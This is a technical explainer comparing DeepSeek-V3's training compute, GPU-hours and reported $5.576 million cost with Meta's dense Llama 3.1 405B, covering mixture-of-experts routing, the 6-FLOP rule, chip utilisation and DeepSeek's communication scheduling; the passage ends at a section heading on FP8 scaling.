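# DeepSeek-V3's training compute and cost compared with dense frontier models

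## The two models and the terms of the comparison

DeepSeek-V3 is a large language model, a program that writes text by predicting it piece by piece. DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, China, released it in December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the cost of the full training as $5.576 million and describes the model's performance as comparable to that of the leading closed models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The claim to assess is therefore that DeepSeek matched the best models of 2024 for about $5.6 million.

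DeepSeek-V3 is usually compared with Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released five months earlier. Meta published Llama's size, the number of tokens it was trained on, the chips used and the chip time, so outsiders can compare the two models on each of these. Much of the comparison depends on how many parameters each model uses at a time. Llama is a dense model, so it uses all its parameters for every token, whereas DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model and uses only a small fraction of its parameters for each token.

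### From the technical report to the fall in Nvidia's shares

DeepSeek put the model online on 25 December without documentation and released the technical report a day later. The popular version of the cost claim appeared almost at once in *DeepSeek_V3.pdf*, a short weblog post by the programmer Simon Willison (2024). He concluded that a developer could now train a model at the 2024 frontier for less than 6 million dollars. He compared DeepSeek's 2.788 million hours of chip time with Meta's 30.84 million, a ratio of eleven, and quoted Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, who described the same ratio as roughly eleven times less compute.

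The alarm came a month later, in response to a different model, R1, which DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025. R1 writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek made it by taking the pretrained version of V3 and training it further by trial and error, rewarding correct final answers. DeepSeek's chatbot became the top free app in Apple's US App Store. On 27 January, shares in Nvidia, whose chips do most of the world's AI training, closed down 16.86 percent. According to *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025), no company had ever lost so much market value in one day.

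*DeepSeek spells crisis for American AI companies* (2025), an agency report published by Fortune, said DeepSeek had spent only 5.6 million dollars on "developing its model", without naming the model, and contrasted this with the billions that American companies had invested. The figure was for V3, but the model then in the news was R1. The report also used "developing" instead of "training", although DeepSeek had expressly excluded its earlier research from the sum. And it presented as money spent an estimate that DeepSeek had calculated from an assumed rental price of 2 dollars per chip-hour.

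Dario Amodei, who runs DeepSeek's competitor Anthropic, objected to the comparison with billions in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay from the same weeks. He thought that people had reacted to the wrong release, and considered V3 the real innovation and R1 much less interesting as engineering. R1's own training cost came out only in September 2025. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* explained that it was 294,000 dollars, on top of about 6 million for the underlying model, but the article's subheading gave 300,000 dollars as the cost of the whole "market-shaking" model. Adding R1's training to V3's raises the total only slightly, to about 5.9 million dollars (own calculation), but it changes what the figure describes. Everything that follows concerns V3.

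### Parameters, tokens and the units of training

A language model consists of a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a fixed procedure for multiplying and adding them. Training adjusts those numbers. The input text is split into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Llama's tokens averaged 3.94 characters in a sample of English that Meta measured. Each developer splits text differently, so a trillion DeepSeek tokens and a trillion Meta tokens are not exactly the same amount of text, though both companies use vocabularies of about 128,000 tokens.

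Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model processes trillions of tokens and learns to predict the next one, which produces the base model. In post-training, the developer uses far less material to turn the base model into an assistant that follows instructions. DeepSeek added a short phase between the two to extend the length of text the model can handle at once from about 4,000 tokens to 128,000. Pretraining took 2.664 million chip-hours, the longer-text phase 119,000 and post-training 5,000. Pretraining took almost 96 percent of the total (own calculation), so it accounts for nearly all of the cost of V3's training run.

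Training effort is measured in two units that people often confuse, FLOP and GPU-hours. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. FLOP/s is a measure of speed, in operations per second. A GPU-hour is one hour's use of one graphics processor, the kind of chip used to train these models. DeepSeek's 2,048 chips needed 3.7 days for each trillion tokens, or roughly 180,000 GPU-hours (2,048 × 3.7 × 24).

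FLOP measure how much computation a training run performs, while GPU-hours measure how long its chips run. The number of FLOP performed in a GPU-hour depends on the chip, the numerical precision and how much of the hour the chip spends waiting for data. Karpathy's "compute" comparison was a ratio of GPU-hours. The ratio of FLOP for these two models happens to be close to it, so the error made little difference here, but a different chip or number format would make the two ratios diverge.

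### One token through a dense layer

Both models are transformers, the standard design for language models since 2017. Llama 3.1 405B looks up a vector of 16,384 numbers for each token and passes that vector through 126 layers in turn. Each layer has two parts. The attention part mixes in information from earlier tokens. The feed-forward part then processes each token's vector separately, expanding the 16,384 numbers to 53,248, transforming them and compressing them back to 16,384.

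Three tables of weights do this work, each with 16,384 × 53,248 entries, and every token goes through every entry, whether it belongs to a recipe or to a proof. From the sizes Meta gives in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) one can work out how much of the model sits there (own calculation):

- one layer: 3 × 16,384 × 53,248 ≈ 2.62 billion parameters
- all layers: 126 × 2.62 billion ≈ 330 billion parameters

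The feed-forward layers hold about four fifths of the dense model's 405 billion parameters, so they are the first place to look for a way to reduce the work per token in a large model. A mixture-of-experts design replaces these layers.

### One token through a mixture-of-experts layer

DeepSeek-V3 uses a shorter vector of 7,168 numbers, which passes through 61 layers. The first three layers have an ordinary feed-forward part like Llama's. Each of the other 58 has 257 small feed-forward networks, called experts, which compress the vector to 2,048 numbers and then restore it to 7,168. One is a shared expert that processes every token. The other 256 are routed experts, and only 8 of them process any given token.

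The selection uses the token's vector after attention, *u*, and a vector of the same length, *e_i*, for each routed expert *i*.

1. The layer multiplies *u* and *e_i* entry by entry, adds up the products and squashes the sum into a number between 0 and 1. This number is the affinity score *s_i*, and there are 256 of them.
2. The 8 experts with the highest scores receive the token. The other 248 do no work on it.
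3. The layer divides each of the 8 scores by their sum, which gives weights *g_i* that add up to 1.
4. The output is *u*, plus the result of the shared expert, plus the results of the 8 routed experts, each multiplied by its *g_i*.

The next layer repeats this process with its own 256 experts and its own scores. Over the whole model, a token passes through 58 × 8 = 464 of the 14,848 routed experts (own calculation), and the next token may pass through a very different set. Nobody assigns the experts subjects such as law or chemistry, and any division of labour among them develops during training.

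Without a correction, this scheme tends to load the experts unevenly. If a few experts receive most of the tokens early on, they learn fastest and then receive even more, while the chips that hold the other experts stand idle. The older remedy was to add a penalty for uneven loads to the quantity that training minimises, but too strong a penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek's engineers relied mainly on a bias added to each expert's score. After every training step, they lowered the bias slightly if the expert had been overloaded and raised it slightly if it had been underloaded. The bias affects only which experts make the top 8, and the weights *g_i* still come from the scores without the bias.

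The hardware imposes a second constraint. Each layer's experts are spread over 64 chips in 8 machines, and a token's vector must be sent to the chips that hold its experts. This traffic offsets part of the arithmetic that a mixture-of-experts model saves, so DeepSeek limited each token to at most 4 machines.

### Where the 671 billion parameters are

DeepSeek gives two sizes for V3, 671 billion total parameters and 37 billion active ones. The total counts all the weights the model stores, the active count only those that take part in processing one token. The gap between the two consists almost entirely of routed experts that do no work on that token. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, checked the total with a single product, multiplying the number of mixture-of-experts layers, the routed experts in each, the three weight tables per expert and the two widths of a table:

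58 × 256 × 3 × 2,048 × 7,168 ≈ 653 billion

The routed experts contain about 97 percent of the model's parameters. The remaining 17 billion or so are in attention, the shared experts, the first three layers and the vocabulary tables.

The active parameter count can be calculated in the same way (own calculation). One expert has 3 × 2,048 × 7,168 ≈ 44 million parameters, so 8 experts in each of 58 layers have 20.4 billion. Adding the 17.1 billion outside the routed experts gives 37.5 billion. This is slightly more than DeepSeek's figure of 37 billion, mostly because it includes the whole input vocabulary table of about 0.9 billion parameters, although each token uses only one row.

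Which model is bigger therefore depends on whether one counts stored weights or weights used per token. Willison called Llama the smaller of the two, which is true of stored weights, but it uses eleven times as many weights per token. The active count matters for training compute, because an expert that does not process a token does no arithmetic on it. The total count matters for memory, because any of DeepSeek-V3's 14,848 experts may be needed for the next token, so all of them have to be loaded somewhere.

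### Why Meta built a dense model

Meta explained in *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024) that it chose a standard transformer over a mixture-of-experts model "to maximize training stability". In training runs of this size, the prediction error can suddenly jump, forcing engineers to return to a saved state and lose the work done since. Routing adds another possible source of failure. This was the first Llama model trained on more than 16,000 chips, and Meta kept the rest of the design simple too, with few changes from the Llama 2 architecture and a fairly simple form of post-training. It expected improvements to come from more and better data and from scale.

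To choose the size of Llama 3.1 405B, Meta trained many small models, found the best balance between parameters and tokens at each of several compute budgets, and extrapolated the trend to its own budget. This gave 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens. Meta settled on 405 billion and 15.6 trillion, having also found that at large budgets small departures from the optimum made little difference to performance. DeepSeek's advantage is therefore unlikely to come from Meta having chosen a badly wrong size for a dense model on its data. Any saving measured against Llama 3.1 405B is relative to its cautious design, which closed developers may or may not have shared.

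DeepSeek took the risk that Meta avoided, but it had already used the same kind of expert layer in DeepSeek-V2, a model with 236 billion total and 21 billion active parameters. DeepSeek reports that V3's training required no rollbacks.

### The reported facts

The table shows what the two developers published. The GPU-hours for Llama come from Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B* model card, a data sheet that accompanies the weights. The card covers three model sizes, and its total of 39.3 million GPU-hours is for all three together.

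| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Design | mixture-of-experts | dense |
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 405 billion |
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 405 billion |
| Layers | 61 | 126 |
| Pretraining tokens | 14.8 trillion | 15.6 trillion |
| Chips | 2,048 Nvidia H800 | up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 |
| GPU-hours | 2.788 million | 30.84 million |
| Number format in training | mostly FP8 | BF16 |
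| Release | December 2024 | July 2024 |

The H800 is a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, which Nvidia could sell to China until the United States tightened its export controls in October 2023. FP8 and BF16 are formats that store a number in 8 and 16 bits respectively. FP8 is less precise but doubles the chip's peak arithmetic rate. DeepSeek used it for most of the large multiplications and kept attention, the routing scores and some other sensitive steps at higher precision. Meta made its FP8 version of Llama after training, to make the finished model cheaper to run.

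The rows are not equally easy to check. Both companies released their weights, so anyone can count the parameters. The tokens and the GPU-hours rest on the developers' word, a point that Amodei makes about DeepSeek's tokens while accepting the company's figure for the sake of argument. An outsider can still test whether the numbers fit one another, and that suggests an order for the questions:

1. How many FLOP did the training of each model take, given its active parameters and its tokens?
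2. Could 2,048 H800s have done DeepSeek's share of that work in the GPU-hours reported?
3. What does the price of 5.576 million dollars cover, and what did DeepSeek have to pay for besides?
4. Are the two models equally capable? If V3 is weaker, part of the apparent saving is only a lower standard.
5. How much of the saving comes from the expert layers, and how much from the number format, the data, the engineering or the use of other models' outputs?
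6. How much cheaper would training have become anyway in the five months between the two releases?

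## Counting the training compute of each model

The number of operations in a training run depends almost entirely on two published figures, the number of active parameters and the number of training tokens. The usual estimate is about 6 FLOP per active parameter per token.

### Where the 6 FLOP come from

Nearly all the arithmetic in a transformer is multiplying vectors by tables of weights. A single weight *w* in one of those tables connects one number *x* in the incoming vector to one number *y* in the outgoing vector. The chip uses *w* three times for each token.

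1. In the forward pass, which produces the prediction, the chip multiplies *w* by *x* and adds the product to the running sum for *y*. That takes 2 FLOP.
2. The chip then compares the prediction with the actual next token and works backwards through the layers, calculating how much each number contributed to the error. To pass the error on from *y* to *x*, it multiplies *w* by the error at *y* and adds the product to a running sum for *x*. That takes another 2 FLOP.
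3. To find out how *w* itself should change, the chip multiplies *x* by the error at *y* and adds the product to a sum that it keeps for *w*. These are the last 2 FLOP.

The forward pass therefore takes 2 FLOP per weight and the backward pass 4. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* lists the same three multiplications for each of the model's weight tables. Many chips multiply and add in a single instruction, but Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* counts this as two operations because chip makers do the same when they state peak speeds. Updating *w* adds negligible compute per token because the chip does it only once per batch. For most of DeepSeek's run, a batch held 15,360 sequences of up to 4,096 tokens, or about 63 million tokens (own calculation).

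Training compute is roughly 6*ND*, where *N* is the number of active parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. In a dense model, *N* includes all the parameters. In a mixture-of-experts model, an expert does no computation for tokens it does not receive, so Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database of models, counts only the active experts.

### The two totals

For the two models the rule gives (own calculation):

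- DeepSeek-V3: 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP
- Llama 3.1 405B: 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The second result matches the figure Meta gives in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. Epoch AI did the same multiplication for DeepSeek-V3 and rounded the answer to 3 × 10^24.

Llama's training thus took about 11.5 times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3's. Llama has 10.9 times as many active parameters and trained on 1.05 times as many tokens, and the compute ratio is the product of the two. Nearly all of the difference therefore comes from the number of parameters used for each token.

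The token count comes only from DeepSeek, but DeepSeek would have had to train V3 on about 171 trillion tokens, more than eleven times what it reported, to use as much compute as Meta (own calculation).

A FLOP count doesn't depend on the number format, so the factor of 11.5 excludes DeepSeek's gains from using FP8. Those gains appear only in chip time and cost.

### The error of counting all 671 billion parameters

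The commonest mistake in this comparison is to put V3's total parameters into the formula:

6 × 671 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP

This figure is 18 times too high and reverses the comparison, making DeepSeek's run 1.6 times the size of Meta's. The mistake is easy to make because people often define *N* in the formula as "the number of parameters", which is correct for a dense model. The reported chip time rules out 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, because each chip would have had to run at about four times the peak speed that Epoch AI assumes for an H800 (own calculation).

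Using the parameter count of the downloadable files instead makes the estimate slightly less accurate. DeepSeek says the files contain 685 billion parameters, including 14 billion for an additional module used in training.

A model's size can be a poor guide to its training compute per token. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a hardware paper by DeepSeek's own engineers, puts V3's training compute at 250 billion FLOP per token and that of Qwen-72B, a dense model from the Chinese company Alibaba, at 394 billion. V3 therefore needs about a third less arithmetic per token than Qwen-72B, although it has nine times as many parameters. From DeepSeek-V2 to V3, total parameters grew 2.8-fold, but compute per token grew only 1.6-fold.

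### What the total does measure

V3's 671 billion parameters take up 671 gigabytes in FP8, which uses one byte per weight. Training requires far more memory. For each parameter, DeepSeek stored a higher-precision master copy and the accumulated gradient, at 4 bytes each, and two running averages that the optimizer uses to set the size of each update, at 2 bytes each. That comes to 12 bytes per parameter, or about 8 terabytes for the whole model, not counting the working copies of the weights or intermediate results (own calculation). A dense model with 37 billion parameters would need about the same arithmetic per token but less than half a terabyte for the same data.

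The total parameter count also increases the traffic between chips, which a FLOP count does not include, because a model of that size does not fit on a few chips. Epoch AI estimated that sending each token's vector to its 8 routed experts in the forward pass, at 2 bytes per number, produced about 10^20 bytes of traffic over pretraining. Sending all of it over the slower links between machines, with the chips doing nothing else, would have taken more than 11 days of a run that lasted about 55. The results also have to travel back, and the backward pass needs its own exchange, so without countermeasures communication would have taken several times longer. DeepSeek's engineers put the ratio of communication to computation at roughly one to one before they made the two run at the same time.

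After training, the total parameter count still determines what hardware can hold the model. For speed and volume, DeepSeek's own service generates V3's answers on units of at least 320 chips, with each chip holding only one expert per layer. For a single user, Zhao and colleagues mention a server costing about $10,000, with one consumer graphics card, that runs the complete model at almost 20 tokens per second.

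### What the rule leaves out

The rule counts only multiplications by weights, so it misses the part of attention in which the model compares each token with the earlier ones. That step multiplies vectors by other vectors, and the compute it needs grows with the length of the text.

Attention runs in parallel units called heads, and both models have 128 of them in every layer. For each earlier token, a head first calculates a score from two vectors and then adds up a third vector, weighted by that score. In V3 the first two vectors have 192 entries and the third has 128, so each earlier token costs 2 × (192 + 128) FLOP per head in the forward pass. In a sequence of 4,096 tokens, a token has on average about 2,048 others before it. Multiplying by 3 to include the backward pass gives (own calculation):

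3 × 2 × (192 + 128) × 128 heads × 61 layers × 2,048 ≈ 31 billion FLOP per token

The weights account for another 220 billion, if one uses the more exact count of 36.7 billion active parameters that DeepSeek gives in the notes to its weight files. The sum of 251 billion agrees almost perfectly with the 250 billion in Zhao and colleagues' paper. (They write "GFLOPS", which normally denotes a speed, but the figures are counts of operations.)

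The engineers give 2,448 billion FLOP per token for Llama. The same calculation as for V3 gives 2,481 billion, with 51 billion for attention and 2,430 billion for the weights, so the two results differ by little more than 1 percent. Their figure for Qwen is about 9 percent below what the weights alone should require under the 6-FLOP rule, so they must have counted somewhat differently. Their figures for the dense models should therefore be relied on only to within 10 percent, which is close enough for this comparison. By their numbers, Llama needs 9.8 times as much compute per token as V3, and 10.3 times as much over the two pretraining runs.

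Counting attention lowers the ratio because it adds about 14 percent to V3's smaller total but, at the same sequence length, only about 2 percent to Llama's. Meta trained on sequences of 8,192 tokens, which would double Llama's figure to about 4 percent. The real figure is lower because Meta prevented tokens from attending to other documents packed into the same sequence.

V3's training included some further work that the rule does not cover.

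During pretraining, V3 used multi-token prediction, which means it predicted both the next token and the one after it. An extra one-layer module made the second prediction, and DeepSeek found that this improved the main model. The module can be discarded after training or kept to speed up text generation. It has 2.4 billion active parameters, of which 0.9 billion are in a lookup table that requires no multiplication. The other 1.5 billion add 9 billion FLOP per token, which increases training compute by about 4 percent.

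**Context extension.** DeepSeek trained V3 for 1,000 steps on sequences of 32,000 tokens and then for another 1,000 on sequences of 128,000. Based on the batch sizes, each phase used about 63 billion tokens (own calculation). Together that is less than 1 percent of the pretraining text, so the 6-FLOP rule would put the compute at less than 1 percent of pretraining too. But the rule leaves out attention, which is substantial at these lengths. In the second phase, attention took about 980 billion FLOP per token, more than four times as much as the weights. With attention included, the extension took about 10^23 FLOP, or 3 percent of the rule's estimate for pretraining. The reported chip time, 4.5 percent of that for pretraining, also suggests a share above 1 percent.

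**Post-training.** This stage took less than 0.2 percent of the chip time, so its compute is too small to affect the total.

Adding everything up for DeepSeek-V3 (own calculation):

| Part of the training | FLOP |
|---|---|
| 6 × active parameters × tokens | 3.29 × 10^24 |
| Attention during pretraining | 0.45 × 10^24 |
| Multi-token-prediction module | 0.14 × 10^24 |
| Context extension | 0.10 × 10^24 |
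| Post-training | about 0.01 × 10^24 |
| Total | about 4.0 × 10^24 |

The simple rule thus undercounts V3's training by nearly a fifth. Counting only pretraining, with attention included for both models and the extra module for V3, lowers the ratio from 11.5 to about 10. Both ratios are defensible, and the evidence supports nothing more precise than "about a tenth of the compute."

Training compute conventionally excludes some operations. To save memory, DeepSeek discarded certain intermediate results from the forward pass and recalculated them in the backward pass. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, excludes such repeated work because it doesn't improve the model's capability. It also excludes versions of a model that the developer abandons. Training compute in this sense covers one finished model, and a company's research compute can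 be far larger.

### Tokens per parameter and the compute-optimal size

DeepSeek and Meta divided their compute between model size and training text very differently. DeepSeek trained on 400 tokens for each active parameter, while Meta trained on 39. Meta chose its ratio by calculation, and people sometimes judge other models against it.

With a fixed compute budget of 6*ND*, a developer who wants a larger model has to train it on less text. A model that is too large has too little training text to make good use of its weights, while one that is too small lacks the capacity to learn from all of its text. A model of the size that gives the lowest prediction error for the budget is called compute-optimal. The term accounts only for training compute. A developer who expects heavy use may prefer a smaller model trained for longer, which takes more compute to train to the same quality but less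 to run. Meta chose this approach for the two smaller Llama models, of 8 and 70 billion parameters.

The small models from which Meta extrapolated the size of the large one had between 40 million and 16 billion parameters, on budgets from 6 × 10^18 to 10^22 FLOP. Meta fitted a formula to the best model at each budget, in which the optimal number of tokens for *C* FLOP is

0.29 × *C*^0.53

Meta extrapolated this formula to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and got 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, which it used as a guide. The final budget was 3,800 times the largest one tested, so the result is sensitive to small errors. The exponent as printed gives only about 10.5 trillion tokens, and 0.54 gives about 19 trillion (own calculation), so Meta must have used an unrounded value in between. This uncertainty matters little, because small departures from the optimum make little difference at large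 budgets.

Scaling Meta's result down to DeepSeek's budget of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP gives a compute-optimal dense model of about 120 billion parameters, trained on about 4.5 trillion tokens (own calculation). V3 has less than a third as many active parameters and was trained on more than three times as many tokens. That is far more tokens than would be compute-optimal for a dense model with V3's active parameter count.

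That judgement does not carry over to a sparse model. In a dense model, *N* represents both the arithmetic done on each token and the capacity to store what the model has learned. In V3, the arithmetic depends on 37 billion parameters, while the capacity depends in some way on all 671 billion. Measured against the total, V3 was trained on only 22 tokens per parameter, fewer than Llama, and would look undertrained. Neither the active nor the total parameter count gives the right ratio. A routed expert receives on average one token in 32, so a typical expert was trained on about 460 billion tokens over the whole run, whereas every weight in Llama's layers was used to process all 15.6 trillion (own calculation). To find the optimum for a sparse model, a developer would have to repeat Meta's experiments with sparse models and vary both the number and the size of the experts. The result would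 also depend on the training text, as Meta's does.

The factor of 10 or 11.5 may understate how much training compute V3's design can save. Meta trained Llama at close to the best size for its compute budget, but DeepSeek may have trained V3 on much more text than was optimal for its size, perhaps to reduce the cost of running it. If so, a larger model trained on less text could have reached the same prediction error with even less compute.

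### The European Union's threshold

The difference in compute has a legal consequence, because the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Developers of such models must evaluate them, report serious incidents and protect them against theft and attack. Llama 3.1 405B is at almost four times the threshold, while DeepSeek-V3 reaches only about 40 percent of it even with all the additions above. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the 6-FLOP formula, with total parameters, only for certain dense models, and a developer who applied it to V3 would wrongly place the model above the threshold. FP8 operations count the same as any others, and the estimate has to be accurate to within 30 percent. Developers must also include the compute used to generate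 synthetic training data that is not public, even for samples they discarded, but they may leave out the training of a model whose outputs they distil. DeepSeek did use data from one of its R1 models in V3's post-training, but generating that data would have had to take another 6 × 10^24 FLOP to bring V3 over the threshold. For a model with V3's active size, that means some 40 to 80 trillion tokens, several times the entire pretraining text (own calculation). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

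## Checking the reported GPU-hours against the hardware

Outsiders cannot directly verify the 2.788 million GPU-hours DeepSeek reported, because none of them metered its cluster. But they can divide the FLOP total by the GPU-hours to get each chip's average speed, and compare that with the peak speed of Nvidia's chips, which DeepSeek does not control. An average above the peak, or an unusually high one, would suggest that DeepSeek had understated the hours.

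### Rebuilding the 2.788 million

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives a pretraining rate of 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens. At that rate, pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens took 2,664,000 GPU-hours, or 54.2 days on 2,048 GPUs. Context extension took another 119,000 GPU-hours and post-training 5,000, bringing the total to 2,788,000 GPU-hours, or 56.7 days on the same number of GPUs. The figures in days are this report's own calculations.

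This calculation proves little by itself, because DeepSeek evidently got the pretraining figure by the same multiplication. Timings that Zhao and colleagues published in May 2025 allow a better check. They compared two ways of wiring the cluster's network and timed a single training step, in which the cluster processes one batch and updates the weights. A step took 19.926 seconds. At 15,360 sequences of 4,096 tokens per batch, that is 3.16 million tokens per second, or 272.8 billion per day, which matches the daily rate they report. These timings also come from DeepSeek, but they are broken down by phase, and the phase times sum to the total for the step.

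At that speed, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54.25 days, or 2.667 million GPU-hours (own calculation). DeepSeek reported 2.664 million, which leaves no time for breakdowns. The reported figure therefore probably covers only the running time at full speed, not the whole time DeepSeek occupied the cluster.

Breakdowns would not have added much to DeepSeek's GPU-hours. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, most of them due to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. At the same failure rate per chip, a cluster an eighth of the size would have had about 52. Reflection, an AI company that trained a model of similar design in 2026, estimates in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that it lost roughly an hour to a typical restart. Losing some 52 hours would add 4 percent to DeepSeek's pretraining. In Reflection's own run, only 77 percent of the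 elapsed time went into training steps that it kept. Even at that rate, DeepSeek's pretraining would have taken only about 3.5 million GPU-hours (own calculation).

### How the H800 differs from the H100

The H800 and H100 both belong to Nvidia's Hopper generation of chips. Zhao and colleagues name two reductions that Nvidia made to the H800 to comply with American export limits. Nvidia reduced its 64-bit arithmetic performance, which matters for scientific simulation but not for training language models. It also cut the bandwidth of NVLink, which connects chips in the same machine, from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second. That is 200 in each direction, of which DeepSeek's engineers could use about 160.

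SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, also notes that both chips run the arithmetic needed for training at the same speed. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering training data, quotes Nvidia's peak for the H100 as 989 trillion FLOP/s in BF16. The FP8 peak is twice that, about 1,980 trillion.

DeepSeek compensated for the slower links in two ways. It gave each eight-chip machine eight InfiniBand network cards, so every chip had its own connection to other machines at 50 gigabytes per second. It also avoided tensor parallelism, a common technique in which several chips split each table of weights and must exchange partial results within every layer. Meta used tensor parallelism across groups of eight H100s.

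### Operations per second on each chip

Dividing the FLOP of pretraining by the number of seconds for which the chips ran gives the average rate per chip (own calculation):

- DeepSeek-V3: 3.29 × 10^24 ÷ (2.664 million × 3,600) ≈ 343 trillion FLOP/s
- Llama 3.1 405B: 3.79 × 10^25 ÷ (30.84 million × 3,600) ≈ 341 trillion FLOP/s

The two rates are almost identical. Engineers usually express such a rate as utilisation, the share of the chip's peak arithmetic rate that goes into operations the model needs. Utilisation was about 35 percent of the BF16 peak in both runs.

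DeepSeek did most of its multiplications in FP8, however, so its chips could in principle have run twice as fast. Utilisation was only 17 percent when measured against the FP8 peak. Epoch AI arrived at 23 percent because it assumed DeepSeek had the plug-in card version of the H800, with a peak of 1,500 trillion FLOP/s. Zhao and colleagues later stated that the cluster uses the faster SXM version, so 17 percent is the better figure. It slightly understates how well the chips were used, because V3's attention step and output layer ran at higher precision and could not have reached the FP8 peak.

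Both companies report higher utilisation than 35 percent. Meta reports 38 to 43 percent, depending on the phase of training. In the main phase, on 16,384 chips, it was 41 percent, or 400 trillion FLOP/s per chip. That figure measures speed while training is running, whereas the average of 341 trillion counts all the GPU-hours, including those lost to interruptions. The 6-FLOP rule also leaves out attention, which would add up to 4 percent and bring Llama's average to about 355 trillion, or 89 percent of 400 trillion. Meta says that more than 90 percent of the elapsed time was useful training, so downtime and attention account for nearly all of the gap between 341 and 400 trillion.

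Zhao and colleagues report 385 trillion FLOP/s per GPU for V3, or 39 percent of the BF16 peak. Attention explains the whole difference from 343 trillion, since it adds about 14 percent to the work per token and DeepSeek's GPU-hours seem to include no downtime. They also report 432 trillion, or 44 percent, which counts attention between a token and the tokens after it. The model never uses those results, so 385 is the figure to compare with Meta's. Meta's chips therefore did slightly more useful arithmetic per second than DeepSeek's while training was running.

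DeepSeek needed only about a tenth of Meta's GPU-hours because V3 required fewer operations. Each chip performed them at about the rate that Meta achieved, so better use of the chips cannot explain the difference. DeepSeek's engineering still mattered a great deal, because chips normally perform operations considerably more slowly when training a sparse model than a dense one.

### Why a sparse model keeps chips waiting

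Most tokens have to leave their chip to reach their experts and then return, in both the forward and backward passes, which makes four trips. Epoch AI estimates that the first trip alone takes 11 days of network time over the whole run, on the deliberately pessimistic assumption that all the traffic uses InfiniBand. On the same assumption, all four trips would take about 45 days (own calculation), compared with the 54 days that pretraining lasted.

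Dense models also need communication, but they do far more arithmetic for each number they send. Nvidia's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports that, without optimisation, exchanging tokens between experts can take up to 60 percent of total training time in a design like V3's.

V3's small matrices add to the difficulty caused by slow links. Chips work most efficiently on large multiplications, and a feed-forward matrix in Llama 405B is 59 times as large as one of V3's expert matrices (own calculation). Nvidia's engineers found that matrix multiplication took about 70 percent of the running time for Llama 405B but less than 50 percent for V3. The rest of the time goes to smaller tasks. Sorting tokens by expert, for example, adds about 9 percent to a layer's running time even after optimisation. The machine's main processor must also send a separate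 command to start each small operation, and the chip idles if the commands arrive too slowly.

### Routing each token to at most four machines

DeepSeek's engineers reduced the traffic by changing the model. Each of the 8 machines holds 32 of a layer's 256 routed experts. If a token's 8 experts were all on different machines, the token would cross the InfiniBand network 8 times. If a token could be sent to any 8 experts, they would be on 5.3 machines on average, assuming that every expert was equally likely to be chosen (own calculation).

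V3 limits the number to 4, in three steps:

1. For each machine, the layer adds up the two highest affinity scores among the experts there.
2. It keeps the four machines with the highest sums.
3. It picks the 8 best experts from those four machines only.

A token sent to several experts on the same machine crosses InfiniBand once, and NVLink then passes copies to the chips that hold those experts. NVLink is about 3.2 times as fast as InfiniBand in this cluster, so it can keep up as long as a token uses no more than about 3.2 experts per machine. DeepSeek calculates that V3 could use up to 13 experts per token instead of 8 with the same communication overhead.

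Four crossings instead of eight would cut the 45 days to about 23. The restriction has a drawback in principle, because a token sometimes misses a high-scoring expert on a fifth machine.

### Overlapping communication and arithmetic with DualPipe

DeepSeek wrote a schedule called DualPipe that overlaps most of the remaining traffic with computation. It also reduces a second source of idle time.

V3's layers are spread over 16 groups of chips. The first group processes a small portion of the batch, passes the results to the second group and starts on the next portion. In the backward pass, the work moves through the groups in reverse order. Idle periods called bubbles occur at the start of each batch, when the later groups have nothing to do yet, and again at the end.

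DualPipe feeds portions of a batch into the pipeline from both ends at once. It also pairs the forward pass of one portion with the backward pass of another, and splits each pass into attention, sending tokens to the experts, the experts' arithmetic, and returning the results. While one portion's data are travelling through the network, the chip does arithmetic for the other. In the backward pass, the chip first computes the error needed by earlier layers. It can compute the changes to a layer's own weights later, when it would otherwise be idle.

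With *P* groups of chips, the idle time in the usual schedule is

(*P* − 1) × (*F* + *B*)

where *F* and *B* are the times for one forward and one backward pass of a portion through one group. In DualPipe it is

(*P*/2 − 1) × (*FB* + *B* − 3*W*)

where *FB* is the time for an overlapped pair of passes and *W* is the part of *B* that can wait. For 16 groups, the first factor falls from 15 to 7, and the second usually shrinks as well.

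In the timings from Zhao and colleagues, the chips spent about 14 of the 19.9 seconds in a step in the overlapped phase and 2.1 seconds, or a tenth of the time, idling in bubbles. DualPipe also requires each chip to hold a second share of the model's weights. DeepSeek had enough memory for this because the experts were spread across so many chips. To keep the data moving, DeepSeek reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for communication. About 15 percent of each chip's processing units therefore did no model arithmetic, which partly explains the low utilisation.

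### FP8 with fine-grained scaling

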